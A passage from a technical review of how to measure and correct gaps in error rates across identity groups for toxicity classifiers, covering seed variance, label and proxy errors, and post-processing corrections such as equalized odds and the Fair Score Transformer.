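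Sampling error in the test set probably can't explain that range. If about 190 of HateXplain's 468 test posts about religion are harmless and the false positive rate is around 0.3, the difference from other posts has a standard error of about 0.04. The range of 0.19 is nearly five times that. All versions were also tested on the same posts, so an unusually difficult set would have affected them all.

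These results cast doubt on comparisons between models. In Baldini's main comparison of more than a dozen models on HateXplain, the largest and smallest gaps differed by about 0.15, no more than the difference between seeds for a single model. A ranking based on one run of each model could easily change with new seeds. Across all runs in the study, model size correlated only weakly with the gap (−0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain), with larger models tending to be slightly fairer.

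These figures describe models from 2018 to 2021, which are tiny by current standards, and may not hold for newer classifiers. But later studies have found the same kind of variation elsewhere. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks on census and image data, with 50 runs per setting. When they fixed the starting weights and varied only the order of the training data, fairness varied as much as when both were random. When they fixed the order and varied the starting weights, most of the variation disappeared. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable.

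To save computation, they suggest measuring how much fairness changes from one pass through the data to the next within a single training run, instead of training repeatedly. But their networks were trained for 300 passes and Baldini's models for only one to three, so this method is of little use for fine-tuned language models.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, separated the error due to training seeds from the error due to test-set sampling in a speech recognition model. They trained the model with six seeds and compared the share of words it got wrong for different groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, this share differed by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. In a separate test on accents, enlarging the test set from 2,333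 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best group nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed effect on most measures but did not remove it.

Which error matters depends on the question. A website that wants to know whether its current classifier is fair has one trained model, so only sampling error counts, and more labelled comments will reduce it. A researcher who claims that one architecture or training method is fairer than another also has to allow for the seed. If σ_test is the sampling error and σ_seed the standard deviation between runs, the average signed difference over k runs on the same test set has a variance of roughly

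σ_test² + σ_seed² / k.

More runs reduce only the second term, and a larger test set reduces only the first. In the subgroup with 20 toxic comments, σ_test is 0.10, so the standard error would be at least 0.10 even with a hundred runs.

Ginjala and colleagues require two single runs to differ by at least 2.77 standard deviations, which is 1.96 × √2 because both runs vary. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, a drop from 0.18 to 0.13 could still be due to chance. Testing whether a correction makes a classifier fairer therefore requires several runs of the uncorrected version as a baseline.

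## Errors in the toxicity and identity labels

The previous sections mostly assumed that every recorded label is correct, but human raters make mistakes about both toxicity and identity. A wrong toxicity label does more damage because it can affect both the group's rate m₁ and the overall rate m, which are averages over comments that raters put in the same toxicity class.

### When raters share the classifier's mistakes

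Suppose a group has 1,000 harmless comments and 200 toxic ones. The classifier flags 200 of the harmless comments and 140 of the toxic ones. Raters wrongly label 150 of the harmless comments as toxic. The result depends on which 150 they pick:

| | Correct labels | All 150 errors on flagged comments | 150 errors at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmless, flagged | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 850 | 170 of 850 |
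| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Labelled toxic, flagged | 140 of 200 | 290 of 350 | 170 of 350 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 83% | 49% |

In the middle column, raters and the classifier mark the same harmless comments as toxic, perhaps because both associate the word "gay" with toxicity. Three-quarters of the classifier's false positives then count as true positives. If the whole test set has 20,000 harmless comments and the classifier flags 1,000 of them, the true gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate is 0.15. The measured gap is 0.016, which an auditor would probably ignore. The group's measured true positive rate also rises to 83%, which makes the classifier seem to protect the group unusually well.

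Random errors in the toxicity labels leave the false positive rate unchanged, but they add harmless comments to the small toxic class. The classifier correctly does not flag these comments, but they are counted as misses. It therefore appears to miss half of the toxic comments about the group, when it actually misses only 30%.

Toxicity classifiers are likely to share mistakes with human labels, because they learn from human ratings. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) trained networks to copy the human labels in Civil Comments, stopped at 95% accuracy, and used the networks' output as a second, more biased set of labels. A classifier trained on 46,232 human labels alone had an average Negative AEG of 0.177 across 13 identities. One that also learned from 878,620 machine labels had 0.182, so the extra labels made harmless comments about these identities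 score slightly higher still. The study used human labels to decide which comments were harmless, and it acknowledges that those labels may be biased too. Both figures therefore leave out any harmless comments that human raters wrongly called toxic.

### Who rates the comments

Whether a label is wrong can depend on who is asked. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of raters judge the same 25,500 Civil Comments texts: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool who identified as neither. All raters were from the United States, were aged 18 to 35, and had passed a screening test. Each pool gave every comment five ratings on a four-point scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic), for a total of 382,500 ratings.

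The average rating from the African American pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on about 12% of the comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Of the comments with these large disagreements, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with equal averages.

The rater pools differed little in how toxic they rated comments overall. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. But this is partly because their disagreements about individual comments largely cancelled out. Equalized odds depends on which comments are labeled toxic, so two pools that label the same number of comments toxic can still produce different gaps in error rates.

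For example, four of the five control raters called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. Perspective API gave this second comment a score of 0.74, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag it. Flagging it would count as a false positive under the control pool's labels but a true positive under the LGBTQ pool's.

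Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one:

| Raters who supplied the training labels | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American | 0.709 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on HateCheck, a test set for hate speech, and worst on Civil Comments. One possible reason is that the Civil Comments labels come from general raters, so a classifier that reproduces LGBTQ raters' judgments is scored as wrong wherever the two groups of raters disagree. The study did not test this explanation.

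The ratings are public, so an analyst can calculate the equalized odds gap three times, once with each pool's labels. If the gap for comments about gay people is 0.05 with one pool's labels and 0.15 with another's, the report should give both. Goyal and colleagues limited the raters' exposure to abuse by drawing 30% of the comments from those that Perspective API scored above 0.6. This is selective annotation for Perspective API and any classifier that behaves like it, so the rates need weighting. Comparing the pools is still informative without weights because all three rated the same comments.

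Members of a group can also misjudge comments that concern them, and they disagree among themselves. Goyal and colleagues leave open what to do when rater pools disagree.

### How far wrong toxicity labels can move a rate

An analyst who suspects errors in the toxicity labels can calculate how much they could affect the fairness evaluation. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for this in criminal justice, where courts use software to predict who will reoffend. The data record arrests, so people who reoffended without being arrested count as not having reoffended.

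The equivalent for comments is abuse that raters missed. Suppose k of a group's comments are toxic but labelled harmless. Let N₀ be the number labelled harmless, of which the classifier flags F₀, and N₁ the number labelled toxic, of which it flags F₁. If k is no larger than F₀ or the number of unflagged comments labelled harmless, the true rates must satisfy

(F₀ − k) / (N₀ − k) ≤ FPR ≤ F₀ / (N₀ − k),

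F₁ / (N₁ + k) ≤ TPR ≤ (F₁ + k) / (N₁ + k).

At one extreme the classifier flagged all k hidden toxic comments, and at the other it flagged none.

In the invented table at the start, 4,000 comments mention religion. The classifier flags 480 of the 3,200 harmless ones and 600 of the 800 toxic ones. If raters missed the toxicity of 80 comments, or 2% of the group, the true false positive rate is between 12.8% and 15.4%. The complement's rate is 5%, so the classifier over-flags harmless religious comments in any case. The true positive rate is between 68% and 77%, compared with 70% in the complement. The classifier may therefore catch abuse in religious comments more often than elsewhere, or less often. (This assumes that the complement's labels are correct, which Fogliato and colleagues also assume for one group in their main analysis.)

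To remove the difference in false positive rates, about 337 of the 480 flagged comments labeled harmless would have to be toxic. An auditor could reread a sample of the 480 to see whether that is plausible.

The true rate's position within these limits depends on whether the classifier flags the hidden toxic comments. Fogliato and colleagues show that the measured true positive rate is too high if the classifier misses hidden cases more often than recorded ones. That is likely for abuse by insinuation, which is harder than slurs for both raters and classifiers to detect.

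Swapping the two classes in the same calculation gives limits on the false positive rate when raters label harmless comments toxic. In the example with 150 such errors on flagged comments, the limits are 5% and 20%. The true rate is at the upper end, but nobody could determine that from the labels alone.

Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, derived a different kind of limit, for an analyst who compares two groups within one topic but has only a classifier's guesses about which comments belong to that topic. Suppose that in each group at least a fraction 1 − p of the comments assigned to the topic belong to it, and that the guess is independent of the toxicity decision, given the true topic and the group. Then each group's measured rate is off by at most p, and the difference between the two groups by at most 2p.

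This bound applies to a noisy covariate, such as topic, and Prost and colleagues point out that the covariate can be the true label, here toxicity. The bound assumes that the analyst knows each comment's group, so it does not cover wrong identity labels. If 5% of the comments labelled toxic in each group are really harmless, the measured difference in true positive rates is off by at most 0.10. If the classifier flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones in both groups, the limit is 0.05, because both measured rates are too low and the errors partly cancel.

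The independence condition is essential. In the middle column of the first table, every comment labelled harmless is harmless, so p = 0 for the group's false positive rate. Yet the measured rate is 14 points too low, because all the raters' errors are on flagged comments. Prost and colleagues have a second bound for such cases, which also requires recall, the share of truly harmless comments that raters label harmless. If precision and recall are both at least 1 − γ in each group, the difference is off by at most 2γ. With precision and recall of 0.9, the limit is 0.2, which they consider too large for most fairness evaluations. In their simulations, 95% of the errors were less than about half the limit.

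### Comments labelled for the wrong group

Identity labels can be wrong too. A rater may tick "Muslim" for a comment about Syria that never mentions religion. Let p now be the fraction of labelled comments in one toxicity class that truly belong to the group. (In Prost's bound, p was the fraction of wrong labels.) If labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's decision, the correctly labelled comments have the group's rate and the others have the complement's. The measured rate is then

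pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀.

The overall rate is πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, as before. Subtracting it gives

measured group-to-overall gap = (p − π)(m₁ − m₀).

When p = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula with the factor 1 − π. In the running example, π = 0.2 and the group-to-complement gap is 0.20. If only 80% of the labelled comments belong to the group, the measured gap is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, instead of the 0.16 it would be with p = 1. If p equals π, the labels are no better than a random draw from the class, and the measured gap is zero.

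The next table gives the fraction of the true group-to-overall gap that remains, which is (p − π)/(1 − π):

| Correct labels p | Group share 3% | Group share 20% | Group share 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For a small group, wrong identity labels shrink the measured gap between the group's rate and the overall rate by a proportion about equal to the fraction of labels that are wrong. The gap shrinks more for a larger group, because the wrongly labelled comments pull its measured rate towards the rate for comments outside the group, which is further from the overall rate than it would be for a small group.

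Comments that belong to the group but have no label enter the formula only through π. An analyst can estimate p by having careful raters recheck a random sample of the labelled comments in each toxicity class. Dividing the measured gap by p − π then recovers the group-to-complement gap, here 0.12/0.6 = 0.20.

If the errors are related to the classifier's decisions, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose the wrongly labelled comments are mostly heated but harmless remarks about immigration, and the classifier flags 40% of them. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32, and the gap is 0.18 instead of 0.16.

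### Filling the blanks with predicted labels

An analyst who wants more identity labels without paying raters can use a proxy, such as a keyword list, an identity classifier or a language model that answers the identity questions. A proxy's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it measures the gap in error rates between groups.

The earlier group has 1,000 harmless comments about religion, in a class of 10,000. The classifier flags half of the 320 explicit mentions, 6% of the 680 indirect ones, and 12% of the whole class. A keyword list might find every explicit mention and nothing else, while another proxy might find a random 320 of the group's comments. Both would miss 680 religious comments and wrongly label none as religious, so both would be 93.2% accurate.

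| | Keyword list | Random 320 | True group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.2% | 93.2% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Group-to-overall gap | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The keyword list fails because it depends on the same words as the toxicity classifier. It finds 80% of the group's flagged comments but only 20% of the unflagged ones. This is selective annotation, and the ratio of 4 between the two rates is worse than any assumed so far for human raters.

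A language model would detect many allusions that a keyword list misses, so its sample should be closer to the whole group. But it could make some of the same mistakes as the toxicity classifier, especially if that classifier is built on a similar model. For instance, both might misinterpret the same sarcastic remark about a faith, and the measured rate would again be too high.

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* found the same weak link between accuracy and usefulness in census data. Its researchers trained a model to predict high incomes and measured the difference in true positive rates between men and women, which was −0.115. They then estimated this difference with predicted instead of recorded gender. These are four of their seven gender classifiers:

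| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | −0.124 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | −0.145 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | −0.205 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | −0.120 |

The least accurate of the seven classifiers gave the best estimate of the true difference. The support vector machine was more accurate, but its estimate was almost twice the true value.

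If the proxy's errors are independent of the decision, given the true label and the group, the estimated difference between the two predicted groups never exceeds the true difference, as in the result of Lamy and colleagues. The paper adds that when the two groups are the same size, the estimated difference shrinks least if all the errors fall in one of them.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 toxic comments mention religion and a proxy makes 200 errors. If it misses 100 comments that mention religion and wrongly flags 100 that don't, the estimated gap is 60% of the true gap. If all 200 errors are misses, or all 200 are wrong flags, the estimate is 71% of the true gap.

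The direction of the errors also matters for the group-to-overall gap. By the formula with p − π, the proxy that only misses comments measures this gap correctly, while the one that only adds comments gives 43% of it. A strict proxy, which labels a comment only when the label is nearly certain to be right, is therefore better for comparing a group with all comments, but only if the comments it misses are typical of the group. The keyword list is as strict as possible, yet it gives the worst estimate because the comments it misses are not typical.

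An analyst who knows both the group and the toxicity of a few comments can estimate the proxy's error rates and undo the shrinkage. The researchers tested this on data about footballers, using names to predict nationality, and age and ability to predict high wages. The independence condition approximately held. The true difference averaged 0.14, and the uncorrected estimate had an average error of 0.083. Correcting it with 250 fully labelled players reduced the error to 0.046. On the census data, the condition failed and the correction made the estimate worse.

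*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) similarly finds that using predicted race shrinks estimated disparities, even when the predictions are highly accurate, but that correlated errors can also make disparities appear where none exist. It recommends treating audits with predicted race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

In Civil Comments, the analyst can check the proxy directly by running it on the identity-rated comments and comparing its output with the human labels, separately for flagged and unflagged comments in each toxicity class. This comparison would easily reveal a proxy that finds 80% of the group's flagged comments but only 20% of the unflagged ones. Because of Jigsaw's preselection, the rated comments may contain too many explicit identity mentions, so a proxy that does well on them could still do worse on the unrated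 ones.

### Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels

Many identity classifiers return a probability that a comment mentions a given group. An analyst can use this probability as a weight, so that a comment with a probability of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a group comment. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) works out the error this weighting causes for a medical tool, using probabilities of race and ethnicity based on patients' names and addresses.

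For the false positive rate, let ε be the average amount by which the probabilities are too high among flagged harmless comments, and ε′ the same for unflagged ones. If m_w is the weighted rate for the group, then in a large sample

m_w − m₁ = [(1 − m_w)mε − m_w(1 − m)ε′] / π.

In the class of 10,000 harmless comments, 10% are group comments (π = 0.10), and the toxicity classifier flags 12% of all comments (m = 0.12) and 20% of group comments (m₁ = 0.20). If the identity classifier's probabilities are correct on average for unflagged comments but 0.05 too high for flagged ones, the 1,200 flagged comments count as 260 group comments instead of 200. The weighted flag rate for the group is then 260/1,060, or 24.5%, and the gap between the group and overall rates rises from 0.08 to 0.125. An overall check of the identity classifier would probably miss this error, because the probabilities are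 only 0.006 too high on average across the class.

Without true group labels, the analyst does not know ε and ε′, so Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values for both and reporting the lowest and highest corrected rates.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, use two estimates that can enclose the true gap. The first weights each comment by its probability, as above, and subtracts the complement's weighted rate. The second is the slope of a regression of the decision on the probability. An invented example with 1,000 harmless comments shows how they work:

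| Probability of mentioning the group | Comments | In the group | Flagged, in the group | Flagged, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 64 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 6 | 76 |

The true false positive rates are 70/200 = 35% in the group and 86/800 = 10.75% outside it, a gap of 0.24. This gap lies between the weighted estimate of 0.20 and the slope estimate of 0.36. The classifier flags 37% of the comments in the upper row and 10.25% in the lower row, and the slope estimate is that difference divided by 0.75.

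This works if the identity probabilities are well calibrated and two conditions hold on average. First, among comments with the same true group status, the classifier must flag those with higher identity probabilities more often. Second, among comments with the same identity probability, it must flag those in the group more often. Both conditions seem plausible for harmless comments, since an explicit identity word tends to raise both the identity probability and the toxicity score. They are less clearly plausible for toxic comments. Elzayn and colleagues check the conditions on a small subset with known groups, and a random sample of newly rated comments could serve as that subset here. On data about voters and criminal defendants, their bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those of earlier methods.

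### Worst-case limits for predicted labels

Even if no comments have both kinds of label, the analyst can calculate the largest gap that a proxy's errors could hide. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* gives a formula for equalized odds that requires only the rates in the two predicted groups, the groups' sizes and the proxy's total errors in each direction.

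In the simplest case, the proxy misses as many group comments as it wrongly adds. Let u be the number of errors in each direction as a fraction of all comments, and let r₁ and r₀ be the fractions of all comments that are in the relevant toxicity class and predicted to be inside or outside the group. The true gap in that class is then at most

|measured gap| + u(1/r₁ + 1/r₀).

Suppose a proxy predicted the identity labels for the 100,000 comments in this reference's first table, and these predictions replaced the true labels. If the proxy missed 100 religious comments and wrongly labeled 100 others as religious, it would be 99.8% accurate.

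| | Measured gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| True positive rate | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The limit for the true positive rate is so high because only 800 toxic comments have the predicted label for religion. In the worst case, all 200 label errors are on toxic comments, and the toxicity classifier flagged none of the 100 comments wrongly given the label and all of the 100 that should have it but don't. Correcting the labels would then raise the group's true positive rate from 75% to 87.5%.

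Knowing how the errors divide between toxic and harmless comments helps a great deal. If toxic comments had only their proportional share of the errors, eight in each direction, the largest possible gap in true positive rates would be 0.06. The identity-rated comments in Civil Comments can be used to estimate this division.

The formula also requires the proxy's errors to be few compared with both the flagged and the unflagged comments in each predicted group and toxicity class. With 1,000 errors in each direction, the proxy would still be 98% accurate, but its errors would outnumber the toxic comments about religion, and the formula would no longer apply. The same problem arose with the paper's census data, where the sex predictor was very accurate but the classifier's false positive rates were too low to meet the condition. Toxicity classifiers often have low false positive rates as well.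 The method worked better on chest X-rays of men and women, both large groups, where it limited the difference in true positive rates to about 0.10 using a sex predictor with an error rate of 2.3%.

The method Ramineni and colleagues used for a bank's incomplete data could also suit a website that has one collection of its own comments, with toxicity labels and the classifier's decisions, and a second collection with identity labels. The presence of a religious word could link the two. With three yes-or-no variables, there are eight unknown proportions and six independent equations, so two proportions remain free. The method tries up to 10,000 combinations of values for those two.

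Suppose 400 of the site's 10,000 harmless comments contain a religious word, and the classifier flags 180 of these and 1,020 of the other 9,600. In the second collection, 80% of harmless comments with a religious word are about religion, and so are 7% of those without one. If the site's comments are similar, roughly 992 of the harmless ones are about religion. The classifier may have flagged anywhere from 100 to 852 of these, so the false positive rate for comments about religion is between 10% and 86%.

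The site could get a single estimate, 22%, only by assuming that the classifier treats religious and other comments alike when both contain the word or both lack it. But this assumption excludes any reaction to indirect mentions of religion, which is part of what the audit should measure. When Ramineni and colleagues made this kind of assumption to estimate a ratio of favourable decisions, their estimate was almost exact on data about criminal defendants and off by 0.05 on census data. Without such an assumption, their ranges for the difference in favourable decisions were 0.57 wide on average, several times larger than the gaps that Baldini and colleagues report.

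## Correcting a classifier with incomplete group labels

An auditor can measure a gap in error rates between groups with identity labels on only some of the comments. Reducing the gap with a correction that treats groups differently requires group information for every comment the correction handles, including comments that nobody has rated yet.

### Changing decisions group by group

Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to impose equalized odds on a finished classifier. Researchers call it post-processing, because it leaves the model alone and changes only its outputs. The corrected decision depends on two things, the original decision Ŷ and the group A, which together have four combinations. For each combination, the method chooses p(ŷ, a), the probability that the corrected decision is a flag. The corrected true positive rate in group a is then

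TPR_a × p(1, a) + (1 − TPR_a) × p(0, a),

and the false positive rate has the same form. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across the two groups. These equations are linear in the four unknown probabilities, and so is the expected cost of errors, so a computer can find the cheapest solution by linear programming.

In the invented table of 100,000 comments at the start, the method gives this result:

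| | Mentions religion | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Original true positive rate | 75% | 70% |
| Original false positive rate | 15% | 5% |
| Flags that the method keeps | 97.4% | 100% |
| Unflagged comments that it flags at random | 0% | 10.1% |
| Corrected true positive rate | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Corrected false positive rate | 14.6% | 14.6% |

The correction reduces the gap to zero, but it removes flags from only about 13 harmless comments about religion and adds flags to about 8,500 other harmless comments. Because the method uses only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, it can lower the false positive rate for religion only by removing flags at random. Lowering that rate to 5% would also cut the true positive rate from 75% to 25%.

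The solution also depends on how much weight each type of error gets. The solution in the table has the lowest total weighted error if a missed toxic comment counts between 2.3 and 36 times as much as a wrongly flagged harmless one. If both count equally, the best way to satisfy equalized odds here is to flag nothing, because only 8% of the comments are toxic.

Using the classifier's scores usually gives a better result. A site can set a higher threshold for comments about religion, which removes the lowest-scoring flags first. Hardt and colleagues show that matching both error rates may still require choosing at random between two thresholds for a group. They also show that the error rates all groups can reach are limited by the group for which the classifier is worst at separating toxic from harmless comments. They see this limit as an incentive to improve the classifier for that group.

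### Fitting the correction with missing labels

To fit the four probabilities, an analyst needs the error rates of both the group and its complement. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when the method still helps if some of the group labels used for fitting are wrong. Their guarantee has two conditions, which must hold in each toxicity class:

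- Among comments that truly belong to the same group, the recorded group is independent of the classifier's decision.
- The share of group members recorded outside the group and the share of non-members recorded inside it add up to no more than 1, and each share is below 1.

If both conditions hold, neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates can grow. If the two shares also add up to less than 1, any existing gap shrinks. But Awasthi and colleagues constructed examples in which a moderate violation of the first condition, or a tiny violation of the second, makes a gap larger.

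Missing identity labels fit this framework if an analyst counts blanks as zeros. When annotators correctly label a fraction q of the group, the two shares are 1 − q and 0, so the second condition holds if there are any labels. The first condition is then the same as the one for measuring m₁, which is that annotators checked the same proportion of the group's flagged comments as of its unflagged ones. Any labels good enough to measure the group's error rates can therefore also be used to fit this correction.

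Suppose annotators gave group labels to a random quarter of the comments about religion in the invented table. Fitting the method to these labels and then applying it with the true groups reduces the group-to-complement gap from 0.10 to less than 0.004. The missing labels have little effect because the group is small, so its unlabelled comments barely change the rates in the recorded complement.

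A simple case has two groups of equal size and group labels that are wrong at random. With perfect labels, the method removes the whole gap. If half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so the classifier looks fair and the method normally doesn't change it. If some but fewer than half are wrong, the classifier looks fairer than it is, so the method changes it in the right direction but by too little.

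A smaller change also usually reduces accuracy less. Awasthi and colleagues conjectured that imperfect labels never lead to more errors than perfect ones, provided the original classifier is at all useful. Their simulations disproved this, but only by a small margin, with an error rate of 40.7% for imperfect labels and 40.0% for perfect ones.

They also tested the method on a drug-use survey of 1,885 people. They predicted each person's gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, correcting with predicted gender reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. The share of wrong decisions rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, compared with 35.2% when they used true gender. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.052 to 0.073, which they attribute to the small sample.

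A further experiment deliberately violated the first condition by corrupting group labels only for people the classifier had misclassified. On census data, the gap grew sharply even with a moderate number of wrong labels. Something similar could happen with toxicity data if an analyst assigned identity labels using keywords that also influence the classifier's predictions.

### When new comments have no label

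Awasthi and colleagues assume that group labels may be imperfect when the method is fitted, but that everyone's true group is known when it is used to make decisions. That is realistic in hiring, but a moderation system has to act on a comment before anyone can label it for identities.

Suppose the site applies the correction from the last example with labels that are just as incomplete, so that only a random quarter of the comments about religion have one. The method treats the rest as comments that don't mention religion, and flags about a tenth of those that the classifier had left alone. The false positive rates become:

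| Harmless comments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About religion, labelled | 15% | 14.7% |
| About religion, unlabelled | 15% | 23.4% |
| All about religion | 15% | 21.2% |
| Not about religion | 5% | 14.4% |
| All comments | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The true gap between the group and its complement falls from 0.10 to 0.07, but harmless comments about religion are more likely to be flagged than before. An auditor who used the same labels would measure a gap of zero, because the rate among labelled comments about religion equals the overall rate.

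The estimate worked for the original classifier because its decisions did not depend on which comments had a label. The corrected decisions depend directly on the label, so the condition for measuring m₁ no longer holds. More labels of the same kind would not reveal the problem unless the auditor could also see how the system treats comments about religion when it has no label for them.

### Adjusting BERT's scores

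This matters for the corrections that Baldini and colleagues tried on BERT. One was the linear program of Hardt and colleagues. The other was the Fair Score Transformer (FST), with which Wei and colleagues enforce their limit ε on differences in mean scores. FST looks for new scores that respect the limit and stay as close as possible to the old ones, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. If r is the old score, the new one is

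r′ = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ),

or simply r when μ = 0. A positive μ lowers the score and a negative one raises it. With μ = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.60 falls to 0.48, which is enough to remove a flag at a threshold of 0.5, while a score of 0.99 falls only to 0.98. FST calculates μ from the comment's group and original score, using one fitted number for each group and toxicity class. If the group is unknown, predicted probabilities of belonging to each group can take its place.

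FST is designed for scores that behave like probabilities, but most of BERT's scores are close to 0 or 1. Baldini and colleagues therefore also tried recalibrating the scores before applying FST, which helped only a little. They fitted FST on part of a development set of 360,975 comments and used the rest to compare values of ε and of the decision threshold. They cut the running time, which had been hours in some cases, to a minute or two by solving one step of the calculation exactly.

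These are their equalized odds gaps between each group and its recorded complement:

| Group | Before FST | After FST |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Muslim | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Christian | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jewish | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| White | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Female | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Male | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT | 0.15 | 0.15 |

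The improvement for religion is large, and Baldini and colleagues describe settings that halve the gap with about a 2% loss of accuracy, but the improvement for race is too small to be meaningful.

The LGBT gap did not change, although the gap for gender, the broad group that includes LGBT comments, halved. FST was set up to correct only the three broad groups. By Borkan's counts, comments about women outnumber comments about homosexuality by about five to one, so an adjustment that works for the gender group as a whole may do little for LGBT comments. A site that checked only the gender group would find a gap of 0.05 and miss the LGBT gap, which is three times as large.

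Xian and colleagues say both corrections rely on group labels at decision time. If so, BERT's corrected scores for labelled comments about religion don't show how the system would treat unlabelled ones, which it handles as non-religious. The drop from 0.18 to 0.08 shows that FST can reduce the gap for labelled comments, but it is weak evidence about a live site, where new comments have no labels. The gaps also don't show whether FST flagged fewer harmless comments about religion or more of the others.

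On Civil Comments, the linear program reduced the gap below the original classifier's but also reduced accuracy somewhat. It offers only one solution, while FST lets a site choose how much accuracy to give up. On HateXplain, the linear program reduced balanced accuracy by more than six points for some models. FST was less effective there, and its improvement on the development set sometimes disappeared on the test set. Missing labels cannot explain this, because every HateXplain post has identity ratings. The small development set of 1,922 posts may be part of the reason.

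Baldini and colleagues also tried changing the threshold for all comments at once. This offered some useful compromises on Civil Comments but did not help on HateXplain. The method needs no group label for a new comment. It also treats labelled and unlabelled comments alike, so an auditor can measure the result as before.

### Predicting the group from the text

A correction can also treat groups differently without human group labels at decision time if a model predicts the group from the text. Xian and colleagues do this with large language models, including models such as GPT-4o that outsiders can use but not retrain. For each Civil Comments text, they use six multiple-choice questions to ask the model whether the comment is toxic and whether it mentions each of five religions. They combine the model's probabilities for the answers into 64 numbers, one for each combination of religions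 and toxicity. A small classifier, trained with a fairness constraint, makes the final decision from these numbers.

Training the small classifier still requires labels. Xian and colleagues used 20,000 comments for training, 20,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing, all from the part of Civil Comments with identity ratings. The method therefore does not need labels on new comments, but the experiment does not test the method with labels missing from the training data. Any bias from Jigsaw's preselection also remains in the rated comments.

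The final decision depends only on the text, so the corrected classifier can be applied to comments that nobody has labelled. An auditor can then use the group-to-overall estimate on the corrected classifier, provided that annotation was not selective with respect to its new decisions. The weak point is the language model's prediction, because if the model misses an indirect reference to Islam, the small classifier treats the comment as if it did not mention Islam.

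The fairness methods generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than the uncorrected classifiers did. With open models, whose internal representations are accessible, classifiers trained on the models' answers also did better across the study's datasets than classifiers trained on those representations. Xian and colleagues attribute this largely to the small number of features in the answers, which a classifier can learn to use from fewer examples.

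The Civil Comments results are less informative about over-flagging of religion in general. The fairness measure leaves out comments that mention none of the five religions, so it tests only whether the classifier treats those religions alike. Its values are also hard to interpret because it is a sum weighted by shares of all comments. For example, if a tenth of the comments are harmless and mention a religion, the most accurate classifier's value of only 0.007 corresponds to an average difference of roughly 7 percentage points.

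The predicted religions may not have contributed much either. When Xian and colleagues left them out and used only the toxicity prediction, performance on Civil Comments did not get worse. A classifier that uses only a toxicity prediction can do little more than move its threshold, so much of the benefit may have come from the threshold change.

In *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) found that existing fairness methods did worse than ordinary training when only some examples had group labels. They propose a related remedy, which predicts the missing labels but assigns random ones where the prediction is uncertain. Assigning random labels weakens the correction but reduces the risk that mistaken predictions push it in the wrong direction.

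### The cost of equal error rates

The 2026 version of Tomar's audit study examines missing labels and the drawbacks of correcting a model. It compares an uncorrected model with four ways to make it fairer, on four prediction tasks that use US census data, such as predicting income. An automatic rule picks the best of these five options, first with all race and sex labels available and then with some or all of them hidden from the methods.

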